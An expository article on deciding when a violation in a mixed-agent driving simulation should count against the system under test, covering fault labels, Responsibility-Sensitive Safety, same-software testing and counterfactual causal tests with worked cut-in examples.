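# Actual causation and blame in mixed-agent simulations: when a violation should not count against the system under test

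## Violations, agents and causal models: the background

A mixed-agent simulation is a simulated world in which an AI system, the *system under test*, acts alongside other agents whose safety is not being measured. The *other agents* are everything else in the simulation that acts, such as the vehicles and pedestrians around a self-driving car, or the simulated users and other AI agents around a language-model assistant. When something goes wrong, the log records the event, but which agent caused it is a separate question. That question belongs to the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event and draws on philosophy, law and computer science. Engineers have run most tests of this kind on driving software, so most of the evidence comes from driving.

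A *violation* is an event that a test counts as a failure, defined by a condition on the simulated world. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe a run as a sequence of paired states (q₀, s₀), (q₁, s₁) and so on, where q is the state of the tested vehicle and s is the state of the objects around it. A program called the oracle checks the sequence against each required property and returns "pass" or "fail".

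Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) define several such conditions in *DynNPC*, a tool that searches for scenarios in which driving software fails. The car has run a red light if its centre is on the stop line while the signal is red and the car is moving. It has hit an illegal line if its centre comes within half the car's width of that line. It has failed to arrive if it finishes more than half a car length from its destination. These conditions leave out why the event happened. That matters little for a red light, because the tested car's own movements usually explain the violation. It matters more for a collision, because two vehicles touch regardless of which one drove into the other.

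### Ways to drive the other agents

The method that needs the fewest resources is *log replay*, in which the other agents repeat recorded movements whatever the system under test does. A script works in much the same way, but a test designer or a search program writes the movements. In both cases, the surroundings evolve as s₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = π(sᵢ) in the notation of Li, Sifakis and colleagues, so their next state depends on their present state and not on what the tested car does. *Reactive agents* follow s₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = π(qᵢ, sᵢ), so the tested car's behaviour affects theirs.

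The usual reactive agent in driving tests is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule. It sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it aims for, s the gap to the car in front, d the gap it tries to keep, and a and δ are constants. On an empty road the car accelerates at close to a, then eases off as it nears v₀. It brakes once the gap in front becomes too small. Other reactive agents are neural networks, which developers train to imitate recorded drivers or train by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a reward. The system can also meet copies of itself, an arrangement known as self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested their driving policies in three of these settings: among copies, among replayed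 human logs and among IDM cars.

A driving system's test score depends partly on the simulated traffic around it, so the score can change even when the software stays the same. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested several planners in 1,000 interaction-heavy scenes while varying the traffic. Their score runs from 0 to 100, and a scene contributes nothing if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. A rule-based planner called PDM scored 24.1 among IDM cars, 30.4 among learned imitators of human drivers and 8.4 among learned agents set to drive cautiously. A planner trained by self-play scored 59.5 among agents trained the same way and 37.1 among replayed logs.

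A replayed car cannot respond when the tested car leaves the original vehicle's path, so it may drive into the tested car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability to respond in simulated traffic. When Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, switched 656 paired episodes from replay to reactive traffic, collisions that were not the tested planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Replay is still common in industry. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at one car maker and found that many of the company's test scenarios remain log-based, although it is moving towards reactive tests.

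### Why raw violation counts mislead

Much of the evidence on misplaced blame comes from fuzzing, a method that automatically alters scenarios (positions, speeds, weather) in search of failures. Lu and colleagues ran five search tools for 12 hours each against Baidu's Apollo software on a four-lane straight road, then sorted the violations by whether Apollo had induced them. Averaged over five repetitions, AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations, 245.8, but Apollo had induced only 36.6 of them (14.89%). BehAVExplor reported the fewest, 101.8, but Apollo had induced 75.8 of them, about twice as many as AV-Fuzzer had found. The raw count would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a tool. DynNPC, which Lu and colleagues developed, did best, with 153.4 of 190.2. The exact shares deserve some caution because the team was evaluating its own tool and sorted the violations partly with a diagnosis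 program built on a language model. Even so, sorting errors would have to be very large to close the gap between AV-Fuzzer's 15% and BehAVExplor's 74%.

The share can also be much more favourable. In *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tu, Niu and colleagues (2025) fuzzed six driving systems, from the industrial-grade Apollo and Autoware to research prototypes and a simple agent included with the CARLA simulator. They tested each system in ten six-hour runs, then reviewed every failure by hand to judge whether the driving system was responsible. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

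| System | Failures in ten runs | Share due to the driving system | Own failures (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 391 | 82.9% | 324 |
| Autoware | 416 | 86.5% | 360 |
| MMFN | 438 | 80.1% | 351 |
| TransFuser | 451 | 83.0% | 374 |
| Roach | 483 | 88.0% | 425 |
| CARLA Behavior Agent | 552 | 81.0% | 447 |

So at least 80.1% of the failures were the driving system's own, and roughly 450 of the 2,731 were not. Even at this level, the correction can change how systems rank. Autoware had fewer failures than MMFN in total but slightly more of its own, though a margin of nine failures over ten runs is small.

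Tu and colleagues divide the remaining 13.5% of Autoware's failures into two groups. Abnormal behaviour by other actors, such as vehicles running into the tested car from behind, accounts for 9.1% of all Autoware failures. Abnormal starting positions, such as pedestrians suddenly appearing on a highway, account for another 4.4%. The pedestrians had not misbehaved, since the fuzzer had put them there, so a failure that is not the system's own may be due to the test rather than to any agent. When the researchers ran their 120 original scenarios without fuzzing, every failure was a driving-system error, which suggests that the fuzzer's random alterations caused the other two kinds of failure.

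The share of accidents not attributable to the tested vehicle varies too much between studies for a standard discount to correct the counts. In figures that Li, Sifakis and colleagues collected from earlier studies, it ranges from 5.9%, in one experiment with other vehicles trained by reinforcement learning, to 100%, in a study where the other cars started in random positions and moved at constant speed. Those cars caused all 1,109 accidents in that study.

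Counting only at-fault collisions can also reverse the comparison between two versions of a system. In tests with replayed human logs, Cornelisse and colleagues recorded collisions in 2.7% of scenarios for a policy trained by self-play alone and in 3.9% for one that had also learned from ten minutes of human driving. When they counted only collisions that a benchmark rule labelled as the policy's fault, the rates were 2.1% and 1.4%. A developer looking only at total collisions would have concluded that the human data did harm. With error margins of about half a point, the second gap is less certain than the first.

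A test can assign blame wrongly in two ways. It may blame the system for what other agents did. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call a version of this *false rejection*, in which the test puts a vehicle in a situation it could not handle within its normal capabilities, then fails it. The opposite error is to excuse a real defect because another agent was involved. (Their companion term, *false acceptance*, means something slightly different, a pass mark so loose that passing proves little.) One of the failures that Lu and colleagues found shows how easily the second error could happen. Two other cars collide while changing lanes and stop well ahead of Apollo with their brake lights on. Apollo perceives the pair as a single large obstacle in the adjacent lane, loses track of the car blocking its own lane and fails to stop in time. A filter that discarded every crash beginning with another agent's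 mistake would discard this one, and with it a perception fault that could kill people on a real road. Wrongly excusing a defect seems more worrying than wrongly blaming the system, which wastes engineers' time and makes a sound system look unsafe, because the excused defect is released with the product.

Violations cannot be attributed by type of event alone. Lu and colleagues describe two crashes that follow a cut-in, where a car moves into the lane just ahead of another. In one, the car swerves in at short distance with an abrupt change of speed. Apollo brakes but cannot avoid it, and they attribute the crash to the other car. In the second, the car signals, leaves a safe distance and completes its lane change, but Apollo brakes too late, and they attribute the crash to Apollo. Both runs satisfy the same violation condition, so distinguishing them requires a model of what would have happened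 if one of the cars had behaved differently.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from other variables and from background conditions. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the idea with a forest fire and three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns; each is otherwise 0. If either source of fire is enough, the equations are

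L = U₁
MD = U₂
FF = max(L, MD)

The background variables U₁ and U₂ stand for the weather that produces lightning and whatever motivates the arsonist. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both sources, the last equation becomes FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, with the right side setting the value of the left, so starting a fire in some other way does not cause lightning to strike.

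A *context* is one setting of the background conditions. When U₁ = U₂ = 1, the only solution to the equations is L = 1, MD = 1 and FF = 1. In a simulator, the context also includes the random draws, so it fixes everything that happened in one run.

An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace MD = U₂ with MD = 0 and solve the equations again in the same context. Lightning still strikes, so the forest burns under the max equation but not under the min equation. In a simulator, the equivalent is a *counterfactual run*, which re-runs a recorded episode with chosen behaviour changed and the context kept the same. The simplest causal tests use such runs to check whether an agent's conduct was necessary for the violation, or whether it was sufficient.

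Whether something counts as a cause depends on the variables in the model. Halpern points out that smoking cannot count as a cause of anyone's lung cancer in a model without a variable for smoking. Likewise, a slow reaction cannot count as a cause in a crash model that omits the tested car's reaction time. In his survey lecture *Actual Causality*, Halpern illustrates the point with a traffic accident: an engineer blames the road design, a mechanic the brakes, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's depression. He regards all four answers as reasonable, because each expert treats different things as background. He also considers this a merit of the approach, since it turns a disagreement about causes into one about which model describes the world better. For a test team, it is also a drawback, because whoever chooses the variables has already ruled out some verdicts.

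The same lecture distinguishes two kinds of causal claim. "Smoking causes cancer" states a general tendency, while "Willard's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer" is about one man's illness. An *actual cause* is a cause in the second sense. A safety team can use many runs to find out whether late braking tends to cause collisions, but to decide whether one recorded collision should count against the system, it needs a claim of the second kind.

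Cause is also distinct from responsibility and fault. Actual causation is all or nothing, while a *degree of responsibility* grades an agent's part in an event from 0 to 1. A voter in an 11–0 election, for example, bears less responsibility for the result than a voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election. Fault depends on what an agent ought to have done. In Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills the patient. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor may bear responsibility of degree 1. If he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, perhaps he is not to blame, although a court may care more about what he should have known. Similarly, a driver's fault depends on whether the driver met a duty such as keeping a safe distance.

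### A cut-in at 8 metres

To make these distinctions concrete, suppose the system under test, S, is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when car A moves into its lane 8 m ahead at a steady 15 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s. S starts braking at 6 m/s² after 1.5 s, when the gap has already shrunk by 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 m. It needs another 5² / (2 × 6) ≈ 2.1 m to match A's speed, or 9.6 m in total. Since S has only 8 m, it hits A about 0.1 s after it begins to brake. If S had started braking after 1.0 s, it would have needed 5.0 + 2.1 = 7.1 m and avoided the collision by about 0.9 m.

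A structural causal model of this case has three variables: G, the gap at which A cuts in; R, the reaction time of S; and C, the collision. The context sets G = 8 and R = 1.5, and C is 1 whenever 5R + 2.1 is at least G. At this gap, S avoids the collision if it reacts within about 1.18 s.

Suppose instead that A cuts in only 4 m ahead. Braking still takes 2.1 m, so S has 1.9 m, or about 0.38 s, to react. With its actual reaction time, S would hit A after 0.8 s, before starting to brake.

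In another variant the gap is again 8 m, but a car B follows S so closely that B would have hit S if S had braked in time to miss A. The wording of the violation now matters, because "S collides with A" and "S collides with any vehicle" both describe the recorded crash, but timely braking by S would have prevented only the first.

In the last variant, S and A both stop on a crossing, with no impact. The violation is the blocked crossing, and its equation has the same form as the one for the dry forest: the crossing is blocked if S, A or both stop there.

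## Fault labels based on position and traffic rules

The quickest way to decide fault is to apply a fixed rule to the recorded run. The rule uses the positions and speeds of the two vehicles that collided, and sometimes the traffic rules that applied to them. This method does not involve re-running the episode with one vehicle behaving differently.

### Labels from the moment of contact

nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for the planning software of self-driving cars, sorts collisions by how the two vehicles met. Distelzweig and colleagues follow it in their own benchmark and give exact thresholds. A vehicle is stationary if it moves at less than 0.1 m/s. The other agent is ahead if it lies within a 60° cone in front of the tested car, behind if it lies within a 30° sector at the rear, and otherwise to the side. The tested car is approaching if the gap between the two is closing at more than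 0.5 m/s. In the category names below, "ego" means the tested car and "track" means the other agent.

| Category | Situation at contact | Tested car at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ego | Tested car is stationary | No |
| Stopped track | Other agent is stationary | Yes |
| Active front | Other agent is ahead and the gap is closing | Yes |
| Active rear | Other agent is behind | Only during a lane change |
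| Active lateral | Any other contact | Only during a lane change |

A car counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted more than 0.3 m sideways relative to its heading. Requiring both conditions avoids labeling a car as changing lanes when it merely clips a second lane on a bend or a narrow road. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is always the tested car's fault.

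In the running example, S is still closing on A at about 4.4 m/s when they touch, so the crash is "active front" and S is at fault. The variant in which A cuts in only 4 m ahead gets the same label, although S then had just 0.38 s to react. The label doesn't depend on anything that happened before contact, so it is the same whether S reacted too slowly or could not have reacted in time. It does depend on the angle of impact. If A is only halfway into the lane and S strikes its side outside the frontal cone, the crash becomes "active lateral" and S is not at fault.

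The rule for pedestrians is harsh, particularly because pedestrians and cyclists in this benchmark replay recorded paths. If the car leaves the original vehicle's path, one of them may run into it, and the contact still counts against the car.

The fault label has little effect on the benchmark's headline score. An episode ends at any collision, and a planner that has not reached its goal scores zero for the scene. An excused collision therefore lowers the score as much as an at-fault one, and the label affects only the separate rate of at-fault collisions.

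### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A more demanding rule bases fault on how each car behaved after the situation became dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS uses formulas to express the "duty of care" in tort law, which is the reasonable care that people owe to those they might harm.

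The central formula gives the safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ is the speed of the front car, ρ is the response time, and a is the hardest acceleration the rear car might apply during that time. After that, the rear car must brake at b₁ or harder, while the front car may brake no harder than b₂. A negative result counts as zero. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, explains that the braking formula includes acceleration because the rear car may do anything during its response time, and the worst it can do is accelerate.

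With a response time of 1 s, no acceleration during it and braking at 6 m/s² for both cars, the safe distance in the running example is 20 + 20²/12 − 15²/12 ≈ 34.6 m. S would have needed only 7.1 m with a 1 s reaction, because A held a steady 15 m/s. The formula gives a longer distance because it also allows for A braking to a standstill.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The *danger threshold* is the start of the unbroken dangerous period that leads up to the crash. Each car's duties depend on which of the two distances became too short last.

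- If it was the lengthwise distance, as when one car closes on another in its lane, the rear car has ρ seconds and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b₂.
- If it was the sideways distance, both cars have ρ seconds and must then stop moving towards each other sideways.

RSS calls this conduct the *proper response*, and a car is responsible for an accident if it did not follow it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) applies the same definition in simulated stress tests.

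Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can occur if every car follows their model's rules, so whenever two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them is responsible. It can still be hard to determine when the danger began. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), a formal study of the model, points out that delays could give the two cars different blame times for the same accident, and that it is not obvious that every accident has a blame time.

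### Blame for an unsafe cut-in

The paper's rule for cut-ins changed between versions. In an early version, blame depended only on the state of the two cars at the first moment when one was in the other's path at an unsafe distance. If that moment was not a cut-in, the rear car was to blame. If it was, both cars were to blame, except that a car was not to blame if it was clearly nearer the centre of the lane and was not moving sideways clearly faster than the other. S was driving along its lane, so under this rule only A would be to blame, regardless of S's reaction time.

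A later version replaced this with the proper response. A was already closer than 34.6 m to S while still in the next lane, so the danger began when the sideways distance between them became too small. A therefore had the basic duty and should have stopped moving sideways. S was not moving sideways and had no duty yet.

Under a second rule, S must carry out a "legal evasive manoeuvre" if one exists and the other car has failed to respond properly. The manoeuvre must end the danger, respect S's basic duties to everyone else and avoid the collision, assuming the other car carries on as it is. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane, even if this breaks a lane-line rule, provided it causes no other collision.

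Suppose A has already failed in its duty by the time it enters the lane. S could have avoided the crash by braking at any point in the next 1.18 s. With a response time of 1 s, it should have been braking when the gap was 3 m, and it needed only 2.1 m to avoid the crash. It started braking at 1.5 s. Under the revised rule, both cars are responsible, A for creating the danger and S for failing to escape it.

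This verdict depends heavily on ρ. If ρ is 1.5 s, S has done all that RSS requires, and A alone is responsible for the same recorded crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to be settled with regulators, and choosing one resembles choosing a human reference driver.

The definition of the evasive duty does not mention a response time, which matters when A cuts in at 4 m. Braking would have worked only if S had started within the first 0.38 s. Read literally, the rule makes S responsible for failing to make a manoeuvre that no car with a 1 s response time could make. Allowing S the response time here too seems closer to the spirit of the model, and it leaves only A responsible.

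The wording and the formula can also differ in the variant with car B close behind S. If S brakes in time to miss A, B hits S. The formal definition requires S only to respect its basic duties to B, and a front car's duty is to brake no harder than b₂. Braking at 6 m/s² satisfies that duty, so S must still brake, and B is responsible for the resulting crash because it followed too closely. Mobileye's proviso about causing no other collision could be read as excusing S. The wording and the formula agree only if being hit from behind does not count as causing the crash.

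The evasive rule also involves a small counterfactual, namely whether different conduct by S would have avoided the collision. Evaluating it means extrapolating A's movement from its present speed and acceleration, which does not require another simulation.

### Fixing responsibility before the run

A tester can also design the scenario so that any collision must be the system's fault. Li and colleagues argue for this because unrestricted searches produce many crashes that are not the system's fault. They cite a manual analysis in which the other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents (78.6%) found by AV-Fuzzer. Even in scenarios from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, the tested car was not to blame for 25 of 104 accidents (24.0%).

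The paper's solution is the *adverse scenario*, in which the tested car has the lower priority in any conflict. For example, it might be joining a main road that the other cars are already on. (One sentence in the paper gives the tested car priority, but the definition and the argument both require it to yield.) The other vehicles must obey the rules of the road but do not have to react to the tested car, so the tester can fix their movements in advance, and simple replay becomes fair. If the tested car hits one of them, it failed to give way.

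The tested car must start with enough free space to respond safely, or the scenario replaces one unfair test with another. It must also be the car that has to yield, which excludes the running example, where A moves into the lane that S already occupies. A tester could reverse the roles and have S cut in ahead of A, but that would test how S changes lanes, not how it responds to another car's bad lane change. Human drivers often make such mistakes, so a test programme limited to adverse scenarios would leave out a large part of driving.

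*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) constrains the other vehicles more loosely. It trains surrounding cars to box in the tested car, then triggers set manoeuvres such as moving into its lane and braking. The surrounding cars must never collide with any vehicle or leave the road. This prevents them from ramming the tested car, but the tested car is not necessarily at fault in every remaining crash. The cut-in manoeuvre begins when the two cars are within one lane's width of each other, typically about 3.5 m. At the speeds of the running example, that gap would leave S less than 0.3 s to start braking.

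In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead ran the tested software in every vehicle. If two copies collide, at least one must have broken a rule or made a poor decision, so the software has a bug whichever car was at fault. Their tool, DoppelTest, uses a genetic algorithm to vary the routes, start times, pedestrians and traffic signals. It favours scenarios in which the vehicles come close together, have crossing routes and make many different decisions.

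In 240 hours of testing Baidu's Apollo, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers checked each by hand and found that 123 revealed bugs, which they sorted into eight types. The most common, with 41 cases, was a failure to react when another road user suddenly changed direction. In another 33 cases, Apollo rolled past a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s. For comparison, the researchers spent the same time testing a single Apollo car among vehicles moving at constant speed. As mentioned earlier, that experiment produced 1,109 collisions, none of them Apollo's fault.

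The 42 remaining DoppelTest scenarios were collisions in which a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. The pedestrians followed fixed paths and did not run Apollo's software, so the guarantee did not cover them. The nuPlan-style label would count all 42 against Apollo, raising its at-fault collisions from 83 to 125. RSS is more lenient here, since a car is not responsible if a pedestrian facing a red light steps out when the car is already too close to stop.

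Running the same software in every vehicle also leaves some faults undetected. DoppelTest gives each copy the exact positions of the others instead of perception output, so it cannot find perception faults such as Apollo mistaking two crashed cars for one obstacle. Huai and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found more bugs in planning. Copies may also drive too well around one another, which could easily hide defects that appear only around other kinds of drivers. The self-play planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested did much better among agents trained the same way than among replayed human drivers.

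Sometimes the copies cause problems that ordinary traffic might not. In one DoppelTest case, a first car crosses the centre line to pass a stopped car, then halts on the line to yield to an oncoming one. The oncoming car treats the first car as an obstacle, tries to go round it by crossing the line, and also gets stuck. The first car then returns to its own lane and hits the car it had been trying to pass, which is now moving at 10 m/s. The bug is real, because the first car should have checked the lane it was entering. But it took three cars with the same driving behaviour to expose it, and the test doesn't show how often mixed traffic would.

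### Hard cases

Suppose S brakes to a stop from 20 m/s for no reason, at 6 m/s², with B 15 m behind at the same speed. If B responds after 1 s and brakes equally hard, it hits S 3 s after S began braking, while S is still moving at 2 m/s. The nuPlan-style label is "active rear", so S is not at fault. S is also not at fault under RSS, because B was closer than the 20 m safe distance for these speeds and S did not brake harder than permitted. Neither result depends on whether S had a reason to stop, so software that brakes for shadows could cause repeated rear-end crashes without being found at fault. Same-software testing would count the crash as a failure, since B would be running the same software as S, but the obvious fix would be to increase B's following distance, which would leave the needless braking in place.

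A car parked in a live lane is even less likely to be blamed. Under the label, a stationary tested car is never at fault, and DoppelTest's collision check applies only to moving vehicles. RSS likewise requires approaching traffic to stop in time if it can see the car. For vehicles hidden from each other, however, RSS sets a range of reasonable speeds, with lower and upper limits, and forbids a vehicle to create a situation outside that range. A car parked just beyond a blind crest could therefore be responsible if the lower limit for that road is above zero.

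The position label becomes arbitrary around the stationary threshold. If a car on the wrong side of the road drives head-on into S while S is moving at 0.05 m/s, S counts as stationary and is not at fault. At 0.2 m/s, S counts as moving and is at fault because the other car is ahead and the gap is closing. The label does not depend on which car is closing the gap, so the same error occurs when a car reverses into a slowly moving S. RSS has a separate rule for vehicles moving towards each other and expects both to brake.

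Both approaches compare vehicles in pairs, so they work poorly when a third car's conduct is decisive. Suppose S follows a lead car at 20 m/s, keeping the safe distance of 20 m. The lead car swerves aside 5 m before a stationary vehicle, leaving S with 25 m when it needs 53.3 m to stop. If the next lane is occupied, S hits the stationary vehicle at about 18 m/s. The position label wrongly puts S at fault for striking a stopped vehicle. Under RSS, S is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front was responding properly to whatever lay ahead. The lead car did respond improperly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether to blame a car that was not in the collision, so RSS may assign blame to no one.

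Collision labels apply only when there is a collision, so the variant in which S and A both block a crossing receives no label.

### The case for cheap labels

Even so, a tester with a million recorded runs has good reasons to begin with such labels. The nuPlan-style rule needs only a lane map and the positions, speeds and headings at contact. RSS needs the movements of the two cars from the danger threshold onwards and a few constants. In DoppelTest, simulating a scenario took 35.94 s on average and checking the record for violations took 2.74 s, so a method that uses existing records avoids the slower step.

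Reproducibility may matter even more. Two teams that apply the same rule to the same log get the same answer, but rerunning the scenario might not reproduce the original crash. Huai and colleagues warn that Apollo's modules can give different outputs each time a scenario runs, which may change the result. Developers can also inspect the rules and, if they dispute a verdict, argue about a particular threshold.

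The labels are often right for common crashes. Of the 1,109 collisions in the constant-speed experiment, 1,097 were vehicles running into the back of an Apollo car that was stopped at a line or cruising normally. The nuPlan-style label would have cleared Apollo in those cases, as the researchers did by hand. The label is also a sensible filter for replayed traffic, which often drives into the tested car, as the AETHER comparison showed.

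Even a correct finding that a car acted improperly does not establish that its conduct affected whether a collision occurred. Suppose S follows A at 20 m/s, exactly 20 m behind, and A brakes at 12 m/s², twice the permitted rate. S responds after 1.2 s instead of 1 s. RSS holds both cars responsible, since neither complied. But A stops within 16.7 m, so S has 36.7 m in which to stop, and it would have needed 53.3 m even if it had responded in 1 s. The extra 0.2 s made the impact harder, but the cars would have collided without it.

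## Necessity and sufficiency: the two basic counterfactual tests

The late response in that last example fails the *but-for test*, under which conduct is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it.

In a structural causal model, the test compares two solutions of the equations in the same context u. Let X be the conduct of S, x what S actually did, and x′ the reference behaviour that the tester puts in its place. The conduct x is a but-for cause of a violation V if

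V = 1 in context u with X = x, and
V = 0 in context u with X = x′.

At the 8 m gap, a reaction time of 1.0 s instead of 1.5 s changes C from 1 to 0, so the slow reaction was a but-for cause of the crash. A's cut-in was also a but-for cause, because S would have hit nothing if A had stayed in its own lane. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) describes a similar crash, in which a red car overtakes while a green car accelerates towards it from the opposite direction. Both cars' actions were necessary for the collision, but how much blame each deserves is a separate question, which the paper leaves to the law and the order of events.

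The result holds only for the context of one run. At the 4 m gap, S would still need 7.1 m with a 1.0 s reaction, so the same slow reaction is no longer a but-for cause.

### Changing an action, a policy or a component

The smallest change a tester can make is to a single action, such as moving the first brake command from 1.5 s to 1.0 s. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl treats such an action as replacing one equation with a constant. A policy is a rule that turns situations into actions, so changing it means replacing the equation with a different function.

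The two changes can give different answers about the same crash. Suppose the reference policy slows down whenever a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, so that S is travelling at 17 m/s when A crosses the line. The gap then closes at 2 m/s, and with a 1.0 s reaction time S needs only 2 × 1.0 + 2² / (2 × 6) ≈ 2.3 m, so it avoids A even with a gap of 4 m. A tester who changes only the reaction time would find that S could not have prevented that crash, while one who changes the whole policy would find that it could. The examples below change only the reaction time, counted from the moment A enters the lane.

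Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, apply the but-for test to the parts of a system. Their aim is to divide liability between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Each component has a specification, which is the function it should compute, and an implementation, which is the function it does compute. A set of components is a but-for cause of a failure if it meets three conditions:

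- **BF1.** The system as built ends up in a failure state.
- **BF2.** With the components in the set replaced by their specifications, the system does not end up in a failure state.
- **BF3.** No smaller set contained in this one would do.

Their worked example is an emergency braking system with a speedometer, a radar and a control unit. The speedometer and the radar each read 20 instead of 10. (The radar measures inverse distance, so a higher reading means a nearer obstacle.) The control unit should multiply the two readings and add 10, but it adds 20. The braking force is therefore 20 × 20 + 20 = 420, and the actuators cannot bear a force of 250 or more. Correcting either the speedometer or the radar alone reduces the force to 10 × 20 + 20 = 220, while correcting the control unit alone reduces it only to 20 × 20 + 10 = 410. The speedometer and the radar are therefore each a cause of the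 failure, but the control unit is not, although it is also faulty.

A replacement part still responds to its inputs, whereas an intervention lets the tester choose any constant as the output. Forcing the control unit's output to zero would prevent the failure even if the unit worked as specified, so a free choice of constants would make a sound component look like a cause. Replacing the component with its specification rules this out. Aryan and colleagues prove that a component that meets its specification never belongs to a but-for cause. Replacing it changes nothing, so a smaller set without it would also prevent the violation, and BF3 excludes the larger set. The same argument applies to agents, so if S already behaved as the reference does, S cannot be a but-for cause of the violation.

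When a specification allows a range instead of one value, as many do, Aryan and colleagues move the faulty output only to the nearest permitted value. If S may take between 0.8 s and 1.2 s to react, its actual reaction time of 1.5 s becomes 1.2 s. S then needs 5 × 1.2 + 2.1 = 8.1 m to stop. A is 8 m away, so S still hits it, and the test does not count S's reaction time as a cause. This gives S the benefit of the slowest reaction that its specification allows.

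### Sufficiency and the probabilities of causation

Conduct is *sufficient* for a violation if it would have produced the violation even if the other agents had shown reference behaviour. To test whether S's conduct was sufficient, the tester keeps it fixed and switches every other agent to reference behaviour. The slow reaction at 8 m was not sufficient, because S would have had nothing to hit if A had been in its own lane. Stopping on the crossing was sufficient, because S would have blocked it with or without A.

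Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. A fire would not have happened without oxygen, but few people would accept oxygen as the explanation, since rooms containing oxygen seldom burn. A shot fired from 1,000 m is unlikely to kill anyone. But if one did, the death would not have happened without it, and a court probably wouldn't acquit the shooter just because the shot was unlikely to hit.

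When a tester doesn't know the full context, necessity and sufficiency become probabilities. Let X = 1 if the suspected cause was present and Y = 1 if the outcome occurred. Y₁ is the value Y would take if X were set to 1, and Y₀ the value it would take if X were set to 0. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities, written here in this notation:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
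PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)
PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

The *probability of necessity*, PN, concerns cases where both the cause and the outcome occurred, and is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The *probability of sufficiency*, PS, concerns cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome. PNS is the chance that the outcome depends on the cause in both directions. The three satisfy

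PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

Outside driving and medicine, *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) applies PN and PS to simulated online communities and matches them to what different people involved in governing a community need to know.

A large hypothetical set of cut-ins, with gaps spread evenly from 4 m to 12 m, illustrates the formulas. S reacts after 1.5 s in a random half (X = 1) and after 1.0 s in the rest (X = 0). Slow reactions end in a collision at gaps up to 9.6 m and fast ones at gaps up to 7.1 m, so the collision rates are 70% and about 39%. Slow-reaction crashes occur at gaps from 4 m to 9.6 m, and a faster reaction would have prevented those above 7.1 m, so PN is 2.5 / 5.6 ≈ 0.45. Fast-reaction runs end safely at gaps from 7.1 m to 12 m, and a slow reaction would have caused a crash in those below 9.6 m, so PS is 2.5 / 4.9 ≈ 0.51. PNS, calculated over all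 the cut-ins, is 2.5 / 8 ≈ 0.31.

A PN of 0.45 is an average over the slow-reaction crashes in this set. It is a poor guide to any single crash, because PN is 1 if the tester knows that the gap was 8 m and 0 if the tester knows that it was 4 m. Pearl computes such counterfactuals in three steps: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background conditions, change the equation, then solve the model again. A simulator that has stored the whole context can skip most of the updating, provided that the re-run reproduces the original.

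Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone, such as the two collision rates, cannot determine any of the three quantities, even when nothing else influences both cause and outcome. For the rates above, their bounds put PN between 0.45 and 0.88. PN equals the lower bound if the cause never prevents the outcome, a condition they call *monotonicity*. This assumption seems safe for slow reactions unless car B is close behind S, because timely braking can then lead to a collision.

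Tian and Pearl also discuss a rule that courts have often used, which holds an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least one half. Here the slow reaction multiplies the risk by only 1.8, so the rule would clear S of every crash in the set, including those at 8 m, where a faster reaction would certainly have prevented the collision.

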